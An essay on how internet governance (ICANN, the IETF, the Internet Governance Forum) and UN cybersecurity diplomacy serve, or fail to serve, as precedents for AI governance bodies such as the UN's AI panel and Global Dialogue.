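# Internet and cybersecurity governance research as a precedent for AI governance

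## Internet governance, cybersecurity governance and AI governance: the background

Internet governance means making the rules, standards and procedures for running and using the internet, from domain names to public policy. Cyber governance is the wider set of rules on conduct in computer networks, including crime, espionage and military operations. Engineers, diplomats and scholars had worked on both for about two decades when AI governance, the study and making of rules for artificial intelligence, became a research field in the late 2010s. People working on AI governance have since borrowed arguments, working methods and institutional designs from the two older fields. How much they borrowed, and how well it fitted, is disputed.

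### The internet's technical core

The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks that can exchange data because they follow the same protocols, which are sets of rules and formats. The Internet Society's *The IANA Functions* (2014), a short guide from a non-profit that supports internet standards, explains how this works with the example of an email. The sending and receiving servers each have a numerical Internet Protocol (IP) address, which works like a telephone number. The part of an email address after the @ sign is a domain name, which people can remember more easily. A worldwide directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), translates the domain name into an IP address. The recipient's software uses a short code in the message to identify the type of file attached. That code is a protocol parameter, one of the agreed values used in a protocol.

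Each of these identifiers has to mean the same thing everywhere. The older version of IP addressing uses 32 binary digits, which gives 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses, and the newer version uses 128, which gives 2^128. Somebody has to hand out the addresses in blocks so that no two networks claim the same address.

The problem is sharper for names, because the DNS is a tree with a single top, the root, which lists endings such as .com and .uk. In its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior internet engineers, considered what would happen if rival organisations published their own roots. Two people who clicked on the same link could reach different websites, and their software would not detect the conflict, because DNS software accepts the first matching answer it receives. The Board also considered splitting the names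 under a domain between two authorities, one for names with an odd number of characters and one for names with an even number. The two would still have to agree on one set of rules beforehand, which would recreate a single name space. The Board therefore considered a single maintainer for each domain, including the root, to be a technical requirement, "not a policy choice".

Who should maintain the root of the domain name system is a policy choice, and much of internet governance grew out of it. The job now belongs to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in 1998 that coordinates domain names and internet addresses. ICANN describes its policymaking as multistakeholder, which means that companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in making the rules, instead of governments alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),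 an open body of engineers, writes most internet protocols.

Internet governance has long covered more than identifiers. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirmed a 2005 definition that covers the shared principles, norms, rules and programmes by which governments, business and civil society shape the internet's evolution and use.

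### Hostile operations between states

A second field, cybersecurity governance, developed as governments learned to break into one another's networks to spy, steal and sabotage. The coordination of internet names and numbers did not address this problem, and diplomats began to ask what restraint states owed each other in cyberspace.

Two difficulties have recurred in their work. The first is attribution, or establishing technically, politically or legally who is responsible for an act. This is difficult because an intruder can route an attack through machines in several other countries. The second is verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. This is difficult because inspectors cannot count copies of a program as they can count missiles.

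Partly for these reasons, the United Nations talks have produced norms rather than a treaty on state operations. These norms are shared expectations about proper conduct, which states follow voluntarily and which are not legally binding. The talks began in small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) and moved to Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs), which all states could join. The second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 (Lopez Conte, 2026, *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*). The Global Mechanism replaced these groups in 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (UNIDIR, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a permanent, open forum for state-led discussions and dates its first substantive plenary to July 2026.

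No single authority oversees these UN forums, ICANN, the IETF and the many other bodies involved. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions a regime complex.

| Year | Internet governance | Cyber governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | ICANN begins work | Russia proposes the first UN resolution on information security |
| 2001 | | The Council of Europe opens its Convention on Cybercrime for signature |
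| 2003–2005 | World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva and Tunis | The first GGE meets (2004) |
| 2006 | The Internet Governance Forum meets for the first time | |
| 2007 | | Cyberattacks disrupt Estonia |
| 2010 | | Researchers discover Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's nuclear programme |
| 2013 | | Legal experts publish the Tallinn Manual on international law and cyber warfare |
| 2015 | | A GGE agrees on eleven norms |
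| 2016 | The United States gives up its oversight of the root | |
| 2017 | | Second edition of the Tallinn Manual |
| 2019 | | The first OEWG opens |
| 2021 | | The second OEWG opens |
| 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | The General Assembly adopts a convention against cybercrime |
| 2025 | The General Assembly makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent | The second OEWG closes |
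| 2026 | | The Global Mechanism begins work |

Internet governance began with less concern about risk than cyber diplomacy, which focused on risk from the start. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a retrospective by an adviser to the UN's 2025 review of that summit, reports that only about 15 per cent of people used the internet at the time and that delegates paid little attention to potential risks.

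### AI governance as a research field

AI governance took shape as a research field between about 2016 and 2020, and much of the written record comes from one group at Oxford. In a 2017 talk, the political scientist Allan Dafoe called for urgent research on grand strategy for AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) developed that call into a research agenda, first drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe put the group's size at almost a dozen people. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote in its annual report for 2018 that the field was "in its infancy and rapidly developing", and by the end of 2019 it was using fellowships to bring in newcomers. These documents date the group more precisely than the field, since lawyers, ethicists and international organisations were drafting principles for AI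 in the same years.

AI governance had a wide remit. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) defined governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. This definition would apply equally well to the internet. According to the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a CISAC talk at Stanford, the work must draw on all of social science and policy expertise. A dozen people with such a wide remit had good reason to look for precedents.

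AI governance researchers had contact with the field of computer security. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe presented the problem of devising global norms and institutions for advanced AI to a workshop on machine learning and security. The two subjects have a lot in common. Both concern software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and send across a border undetected. Both are dual use, with harmful and harmless, or military and civilian, uses; a program that finds flaws in code helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. Companies own most of the networks and most of the leading AI models, so governments depend on firms they do not run. The technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Secrecy is common in both. Governments hide how they enter networks so that their targets don't fix the flaws, and many AI companies keep their training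 methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret.

Malware and AI are less alike in the resources needed to make them. A small team with ordinary computers can write damaging malware, but training a leading AI model takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. Chips are physical goods that pass through factories and customs posts, which makes them easier to count than anything cyber diplomats had to work with.

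### How a precedent travels

Ideas can pass from one field to another in three ways. Writers can argue by comparison, using an older case as a model or a warning. A field can also borrow tools. Computer security, for example, has supplied coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a security flaw about it before telling the public, and red teaming, which means having a friendly team attack a system to find its weaknesses. Finally, people can change fields and bring their habits, contacts and assumptions with them.

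Most of the visible comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are with nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and judged nuclear models to be dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. Because Hatz searched for nuclear terms, the count does not show how common internet comparisons are, but the chapter lists the internet among the technologies to which researchers often compare AI. It also describes an early study that included cyber, in which Allen and Chan (2017) looked for lessons in how the United States government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology.

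Hatz argues that many uses of an analogy survive the usual objection to such comparisons, which is that the technologies differ. An older case can supply concepts for describing a strategic situation, make it possible to discuss a radical proposal, or show that a successful policy would fail under new conditions. This argument is sound for warnings and vocabulary, but it doesn't support copying an institution, because the copy has to work in its new setting.

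Two groups of people with similar problems may arrive at similar answers independently, so a claim that one borrowed from the other needs a citation, an acknowledgement or shared authors. Citations show ICANN's influence on proposals for AI governance. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, cites Turner, who argues that ICANN offers a model for governing AI internationally, and Gutierrez and colleagues, who count ICANN among the more successful cases of soft law (rules without legal force).

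In the resolution of December 2025, the UN General Assembly welcomed a Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance that would involve governments and "all relevant stakeholders". A few paragraphs later, the same resolution used almost the same words about internet governance. But the passage on the Dialogue does not cite the Internet Governance Forum as its model, and without a drafter's account or some other record, the similar wording does not establish that it was.

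The test can overstate or understate the precedent's influence. A citation shows that an author had the precedent in mind, but not that it changed what anyone did. Practitioners seldom write footnotes, so some real borrowing will have left no record.

### RAND's comparison of four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares generative AI with the internet, nuclear technology, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a statement from Mozilla had called for openness, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause in some research, much as biologists did in the 1970s. The four cases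 also differ considerably, which widened the range of lessons. For each, Vermeer wrote a short history of its governance, judged the outcome and listed similarities to and differences from generative AI. The study is one analyst's structured judgement, and it can show whether a popular comparison holds up but not whether an unpopular one would have been more useful.

Vermeer identifies three themes. Governance lasts where the people concerned keep agreeing on norms. Controls on physical things work much better than controls on knowledge or code. Governments and private parties have to work together, whether or not anyone planned for it.

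Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, illustrates all of them. In 1979 the US National Security Agency opened talks with academics and reached a consensus on limited security review of their research. Over the next two decades that consensus gradually broke down as the government restricted exports of strong encryption and commercial demand for it grew. Determined users abroad obtained it anyway, and American software firms lost sales. The deliberately weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2015 and later.

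Vermeer's table of characteristics puts the four side by side:

| Technology | Dangerous to security or safety | Dual use | Hard for new developers to enter | Has physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

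Vermeer argues that AI resembles the internet in two respects. Both are information technologies whose end products are not physical, although physical equipment carries them. Both also developed mainly for non-military uses, and as of 2024 public bodies did not lead the governance of either. But the internet's founders saw no overt danger to human safety or national security, whereas people have associated AI with such dangers from its beginnings. Vermeer adds that the internet's norms of openness came from a community that shared them, and that anyone who proposes the same norms for AI must explain how those norms would restrain rivals racing to develop it.

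The "No" on the internet's dangers fits the internet of its founders' time but would surprise a cyber diplomat today. None of Vermeer's four cases covers the effort to restrain state operations in computer networks, though encryption comes closest. The study therefore tests internet governance as a precedent but largely leaves out cybersecurity governance.

According to Vermeer, elements of nuclear governance may suit AI if it proves dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI poses minimal risks, the internet's governance model may be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer suggests drawing on the governance of genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

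Events have since made the minimal-risk case harder to defend. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay, finds that the comparison with the internet and nuclear non-proliferation is still in use, but reports that cybersecurity concerns had begun to shift the debate by mid-2026, after the release of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

### Charles Mok's contrary view

Charles Mok is a trustee of the Internet Society who once chaired a regional body within ICANN and now studies AI governance at Stanford. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, 2026), Mok writes that internet governance veterans like to imagine applying their experience to AI, but that people in AI governance never thought about internet governance at all. Mok thinks many of them, perhaps most, have no idea what it is or have never heard of ICANN.

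Mok offers this as an insider's observation, without a survey or citation count. It is too strong if taken literally, since Turner and Gutierrez and colleagues had plainly heard of ICANN. But it is believable as a description of the typical researcher or official, and it fits Hatz's finding that nuclear comparisons dominate. It also concerns only internet governance. A researcher who has never heard of ICANN may still know computer security well, and may have learned red teaming from that field.

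## Multistakeholder governance and the example of ICANN

ICANN is the usual example of multistakeholder governance because companies, engineers and user groups write policies there that bind much of the domain name industry, while governments advise. Anyone who proposes ICANN as a model for AI has to explain where ICANN's authority comes from and whether anything similar exists for AI.

### How ICANN makes a policy, and how people challenge it

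ICANN's bylaws divide policymaking among three supporting organisations. One deals with IP addresses and another with country domains such as .uk. The third, the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), deals with generic domains such as .com and .org. Its council has two houses. The first represents companies that hold ICANN contracts, namely the registries that keep the database for an ending such as .org and the registrars that sell names to the public. The second represents business users, internet providers and non-commercial users.

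A policy on generic domains goes through five steps:

1. The council, the ICANN board or an advisory committee asks staff for a report on a problem. Unless the request came from the board, the council votes on whether to open a formal process.
2. A working group drafts recommendations, publishes them for public comment and revises them.
3. The council votes. A supermajority means two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other.
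4. The board votes. It must adopt recommendations that won a supermajority unless more than two-thirds of the directors decide that the policy is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community.
5. Staff turn the policy into detailed requirements, which registries and registrars must follow under their contracts.

Governments can advise the board at any time through the Governmental Advisory Committee, but no government official may serve as a voting director. If no committee member formally objects to a piece of advice, the board needs at least 60 per cent of its votes to reject it. The board must then look for a solution that both sides accept.

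A company or group harmed by an ICANN decision can ask the board to reconsider, and can also request an independent review. In that review, a panel of outside arbitrators decides only whether the board or staff broke ICANN's bylaws or articles of incorporation. The ruling is binding under the bylaws in force since 2016, but the panel does not write a better policy or award a disputed domain.

The dispute over .amazon involved most of these bodies. Amazon applied to run the domain, but Brazil and Peru, which contain parts of the Amazon region, objected. The governmental committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it in 2014. Amazon asked for an independent review and won in 2017, because the board had followed the committee's advice without adequate reasons of its own. The board reconsidered the application and let it proceed in 2019.

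### The UN summits of 2003 and 2005

When ICANN was founded, people described its model as "privatization" rather than multistakeholder governance. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied ICANN and taken part in it for some twenty years, traces the design to a 1997 Clinton administration policy paper. The administration wanted the domain name system to be run through private contracts instead of government regulation. The early years went badly enough that in 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it.

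Many governments already thought ICANN had too much power. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, they asked why a Californian non-profit was making global policy, and why the United States alone supervised it. They could not settle the matter in Geneva and called for a working group to define internet governance. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, one of its 40 members and later an ICANN director, recalls the debate in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. Some members wanted a definition confined to names, addresses and protocols, but the group chose a broader one that also covered public policy questions such as cybersecurity and human rights.

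Governments adopted this definition in 2005 in paragraph 34 of the Tunis Agenda, the summit's final document, and the General Assembly reaffirmed it twenty years later. Under it, each group acts "in their respective roles", and the next paragraph gives states the authority over public policy. According to Mueller, the internet community adopted the word "multistakeholder" during these negotiations because it appealed to the governments and non-governmental organisations active around the UN, and this compromise weakened the community's claim to govern itself. The Agenda also misdescribed ICANN, where companies and user groups were already making public policy for domain names and governments could only advise.

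The Tunis summit also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where all these groups talk on equal terms but make no binding decisions. The 2025 review kept both the definition and the forum. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) dates the review's adoption to 17 December 2025 and describes it as a consensus, but Kleinwächter notes that more than a dozen states voiced dissatisfaction with the text.

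### The end of American oversight in 2016

Until 2016, ICANN managed the internet's central registries under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which approved changes to the root zone. American officials had meant to end this oversight much sooner, and their 1998 policy paper on ICANN set a target date of 30 September 2000.

In the Internet Governance Project keynote, Mueller credits two events with ending the delay. In late 2012, governments argued over a revised treaty on international telecommunications, and the United States opposed giving states more power over the internet. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, exposed mass surveillance of internet traffic by the United States. After these events, it was awkward for American officials to resist government control of the internet at the UN while exercising such control over ICANN.

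In early 2014 the Department of Commerce announced that it would hand its role to the global internet community and would not accept a plan that replaced it with governments or an intergovernmental body. ICANN's participants spent two years working on the replacement. They strengthened independent review and let the supporting organisations and some advisory committees, acting together, remove directors and reject budgets. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, despite opposition from Senator Ted Cruz and Donald Trump.

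ICANN took 18 years to become independent, and its independence depended on a government choosing to give up the authority it held. A new body for AI could not receive authority in the same way, because no single government holds equivalent authority over AI worldwide.

### Why the arrangement holds

The first reason is that everyone needs the same root. Suppose network operators can each choose between two roots, and a root is worth more to each operator the more of the others use it. If they all use the first root, an operator who switches alone can no longer reach any of the others. No operator gains by switching alone, so the shared root is a Nash equilibrium, a term Mueller applies to the single name space. The same would be true of the second root if everyone had started there. This explains why the internet keeps one root, but not why ICANN should run it. Governments at Tunis could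 dispute ICANN's authority while agreeing that there should be only one root.

ICANN's task is also narrow. Its bylaws bar it from regulating content, so a government can object to what a website publishes without being in dispute with ICANN. Mueller thinks the existing internet bodies would probably ruin their performance at their current jobs if they took on wider questions, such as social media moderation or liability for AI.

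ICANN enforces its policies through contracts. A registrar that ignores the policies can lose its accreditation and with it the right to sell names in the generic domains. The contracts also bring in money. Charles Mok pointed out in the CircleID article on aligning the two fields that registries and registrars can charge for a name because it has to be unique, and that their fees pay for ICANN's work. The contracts' reach is limited because the operators of country domains mostly fall outside the GNSO's policies.

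Finally, ICANN started early, when domain names were new and, by Mueller's count, only one national government had authority over them. Governments have since become more assertive. The Internet Governance Project keynote describes a European cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, that regulates registries and registrars. It also describes an American law on reporting cyber incidents that would have covered them until ICANN asked for an exemption.

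### Reusing the 2005 definition for AI

The Internet Governance Forum began discussing AI in the mid-2010s and set up a Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence in the early 2020s. The network's members discussed how principles from internet governance, such as openness and bottom-up policymaking, could serve as a basis for governing AI. By 2025, according to Kleinwächter, nearly half of the sessions at the forum's annual meeting dealt with AI. This documents borrowing from internet governance by people who already worked on the internet. It doesn't show that officials and companies working on AI took up the results, and it is compatible with Mok's impression that most of these officials and companies had never heard of ICANN.

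In a written statement to the UN's consultations on AI governance in April 2026, reproduced in CircleID, Kleinwächter observed that "AI governance" has no agreed definition, just as "internet governance" had none in 2003, and that people use the term to mean different things. He proposed working towards a definition, starting from the 2005 definition of internet governance. Three of its elements would carry over: all stakeholder groups take part, they share principles and procedures, and the subject includes politics as well as technology.

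He conceded that AI differs from the internet in two ways. First, its risks are higher and political, whereas in the early 2000s people saw the internet mainly as an opportunity and worried about technical dangers. AI therefore needs rules far more than the internet did at that time, when technical experts could safely handle its daily operations. Second, AI can act autonomously. Some institution was always responsible for an internet server or registry, but an autonomous weapon could identify and kill a person without a human decision.

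The first concession weakens the proposal more than Kleinwächter acknowledges. If AI needs binding rules, somebody has to impose them on companies and states that would rather not comply, and the 2005 definition provides no way to do that. ICANN can impose rules only through its contracts. The definition is more useful for the narrower task of deciding who should take part and what they should discuss.

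### The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to non-military uses of AI, and neither can make rules. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from the same country or employer. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings governments and other stakeholders together for up to two days a year. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair it and write a summary.

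The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States cast the only vote against a different resolution that day, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American opposition became clear over the following months. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the US government did not attend the Dialogue's launch that September, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

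On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, whom the Secretary-General had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

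Later that month the head of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, went further. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that AI governance must be local and that forums such as the UN Dialogue maintain an atmosphere of fear. The United States has been less absolute in practice. It signed a joint declaration with 91 other countries and organisations at the same summit, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and it sent a White House adviser to speak at the first full Dialogue.

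That meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, though some commentators give the figure as 193. The consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building countries' capacity first in these submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

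In a preliminary report, the panel argued that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Ressa had earlier co-chaired the Internet Governance Forum's leadership panel, so internet governance and AI governance shared at least one senior figure.

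The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for many parties to cooperate. On cooperation, they concluded that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Kleinwächter had told the UN much the same in April, but the similarity does not show that they took the idea from him.

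Governments' own statements suggest weaker consensus on human rights than the co-chairs' summary does. The statements are better evidence of what states would agree to, since the co-chairs wrote the summary on their own authority. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis published by EJIL: Talk!, finds no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay put human rights law at the centre of theirs. According to the analysis, access to AI technology is the only theme that could produce commitments.

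The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue is legitimate because every country can take part, but that this also makes it hard to get beyond what every country already accepts. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

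### AI has no root

Mueller doubts that any such body can govern AI. In the Internet Governance Project keynote, he asks what leverage it would have, since AI has "no centralized root zone" to give companies and rival states a shared interest in one institution. Mok argues that people once aspired to a single internet, but hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI", and many countries regard their own AI system as protection for their language and culture. In terms of the earlier model, a country that trains a separate system stays in contact with everyone else, so it would lose much less by leaving a common AI institution than by leaving the root.

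AI's closest equivalent to a central control point is probably compute. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But a country gains from using the same DNS root as its rivals, whereas depending on a rival's chips gives it a reason to build its own. The two governments best placed to use compute as a control point are also competing with each other. The lack of a shared root rules out a copy of ICANN, but stakeholders can still be consulted without one.

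### Who decides

Mueller's second criticism applies to the internet as much as to AI. In CircleID's *Why We Need to Discard the Word “Multistakeholder”*, he argues that there is no single multistakeholder model to export. Internet bodies represent people in very different ways. In the IETF, for instance, engineers speak for themselves rather than for a stakeholder group. Their common feature is that non-state actors make the decisions. An organisation can call itself multistakeholder and invite hundreds of groups to speak while leaving every decision to governments.

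Alexander Klimburg regards multistakeholderism as the principle that makes internet governance legitimate, and he found the phrase "all stakeholders" in the 1998 American policy paper. Mueller replies that the paper gave those stakeholders votes in ICANN's councils and kept governments off its board.

His test, who decides after everyone has spoken, separates the bodies in this section better than the label does:

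| Body | What it produces | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Policies on generic domains | GNSO council and ICANN board; governments advise | Yes, through contracts |
| Internet Governance Forum | Discussion | Nobody | No |
| UN AI panel | Annual scientific report | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Co-chairs' summary; common understandings in 2027 | Two ambassadors; governments in 2027 | No |

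By this test, the UN has not transferred ICANN's model to AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is closer to the Internet Governance Forum. Its 2027 consultations follow the Tunis compromise, in which other stakeholders contribute and governments agree on the text.

### ICANN's accountability record

In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele argues against copying ICANN. Her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run .africa and won an independent review against ICANN, but did not get the domain. She uses this and other cases to argue that claimants who win often receive no meaningful remedy. One company that applied for .inc, .llc and .llp won its review, and the panel ordered ICANN to pay it $235,000 in fees, but by her account ICANN still refused the applications. She wants any AI institution to have a forum that can examine staff conduct as well as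 board decisions, and to give developing countries a part in writing the rules.

Bekele was a party to one of these disputes and chose the others, so her list cannot show how often review fails. Amazon, which she also cites, did get its domain after winning. But her complaint is consistent with how the process works, since a panel can find that ICANN broke its bylaws and the board then decides what to do about it. Mueller, who considers independent review one of ICANN's real achievements, is comparing it with UN bodies where participants have no recourse. Both can be right, because ICANN's review is a weak remedy but still stronger than anything in the UN's arrangements for AI.

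Mok replied in the comments that Bekele had misread him. He said he accepted her examples as true and did not think ICANN could be a model for AI. His point was that ICANN had included civil society from the beginning and AI governance had not. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN a "potential model".

### Whether "AI" is something a body can govern

The last objection is to treating AI as a single thing to govern. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that "AI" is a loose label for many applications of computing, which all depend on devices, networks, data and software. The problems people attribute to AI arose earlier with the internet and other kinds of computing. Governing AI as a whole would therefore mean governing chips, data, cloud services and software together. Mueller thinks proposals to do so either are unworkable or would concentrate power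 dangerously.

This argument is persuasive against a single institution for everything that people call AI. ICANN works partly because anyone can tell whether a dispute concerns a domain name, whereas AI has no such clear boundary. The argument is weaker against rules for a narrower class of systems. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of June 2026 that sets up a process for designating "covered frontier models" and lets their developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Officials can disagree about which models to designate, but they do not have to define AI in general to decide.

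## Technical standards written by private bodies

ICANN can enforce its policies through contracts, but the IETF has no contracts with the companies that use its protocols and no legal power over anyone. Companies follow its standards anyway, and some people working on AI governance hope standards could coordinate AI developers in a similar way.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard can spread without a law behind it if companies gain by adopting it. A laptop maker that invented its own version of Wi-Fi would sell laptops that couldn't connect to anyone's router, so nobody has to police the Wi-Fi standard. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) calls these network standards and contrasts them with enforced standards, which limit harm to outsiders. A factory that installs filters pays for them, but its neighbours get the cleaner air, so a pollution standard spreads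 only if somebody rewards the companies that follow it or penalises those that don't.

Governments can use their purchasing to reward companies that follow standards. The US Department of Defense cites software engineering standards in its requests for bids, writes them into contracts and judges contractors against them. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. A company that follows a recognised standard may also have a better defence in a lawsuit and pay less for insurance. Trade rules add some pressure, because members of the World Trade Organization must base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

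These incentives can be strong. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), even though certifying one site could cost more than $100,000. Cihon also says that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

### How the IETF decides

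The IETF mostly writes network standards. It has no members, and governments have no seats in it. Anyone can join a mailing list and submit a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. If a working group adopts the draft, participants revise it until the group's chairs judge that there is rough consensus, meaning the group has dealt with the objections even if some people still disagree. To gauge the strength of opinion without a vote, chairs often ask a room to hum for or against an option. A steering group of senior engineers then approves the text for publication as a Request for Comments (RFC), the series in which internet standards appear.

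Most proposals to the IETF fail. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) uses the IETF's records from 2000 to 2019 to show that working groups adopt about 20 per cent of drafts, and that about 75 per cent of those, or roughly 15 per cent of all drafts, become RFCs.

The IETF also expects working code. According to *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020), a specification can become a full Internet Standard only when several implementations of it work together. If two teams implementing it read an ambiguous sentence differently, their programs will fail to exchange data, and the authors will learn that they need to rewrite the sentence.

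*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the Nominating Committee as one of the IETF's most distinctive features. The IETF draws the committee's ten members at random from volunteers with a record of participation, such as attendance at three of the last five meetings, so no company or government can appoint them. They serve for a year and choose who fills the senior posts, including those on the steering group and the Internet Architecture Board. If 20 eligible participants petition to remove a leader, a second randomly drawn committee can do so by a three-quarters majority.

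### How TCP/IP defeated OSI

The internet's basic protocols are the Internet Protocol, which addresses and routes packets of data, and the Transmission Control Protocol, which makes sure the packets arrive complete and in order. In the 1980s this pair, known as TCP/IP, had a rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). ISO and an international committee on telephone and telegraph standards developed OSI with the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM.

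National delegations negotiated OSI over many years and aimed to finish the specifications before anyone built products. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the delegations' competing interests made the specifications so complex that engineers struggled to build compatible systems from them. TCP/IP already worked, and universities were adopting it quickly. It had been the only protocol on ARPANET, the American military research network, since January 1983. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. The growth of the web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace, and American and European mandates for OSI faded. Some pieces of OSI survived, including the format for the digital certificates that websites use today.

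In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published on BLOG@CACM, Mallik Tatipamula and Vinton Cerf credit TCP/IP's success to its being lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy anywhere, and conclude that AI needs its own equivalent of the IETF. Cerf helped design TCP/IP and is now a vice president at Google, so he has both expertise and a stake in the question. TCP/IP's head start may have mattered as much as its simplicity, and one case can't show which mattered more. Its success also wasn't simply a win for private engineers over governments, since the US Department of Defense had paid for most of the early work on the internet. It is better evidence that a specification with working products and a growing number of users will beat one that has neither.

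### Cihon's case for international AI standards

Cihon wrote his 2019 report as an affiliate of GovAI, then part of Oxford University. He feared that countries would compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly, and he argued that international standards could counter this by spreading safe practices. Standards could also build trust between rival laboratories, because a public commitment to a standard reveals something about how a laboratory works without exposing its research.

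Cihon expected a standard to spread from one large market. If the standard became law there, multinational companies might follow it everywhere to simplify their administration. They would then have a reason to lobby other governments to impose the same costs on local competitors. After the United States regulated chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban.

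One of Cihon's main precedents came from cybersecurity. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Cihon had also co-written a master's thesis on how to increase the use of the European Union's proposed cybersecurity certificates, and he cites it for the point about lawsuits and insurance.

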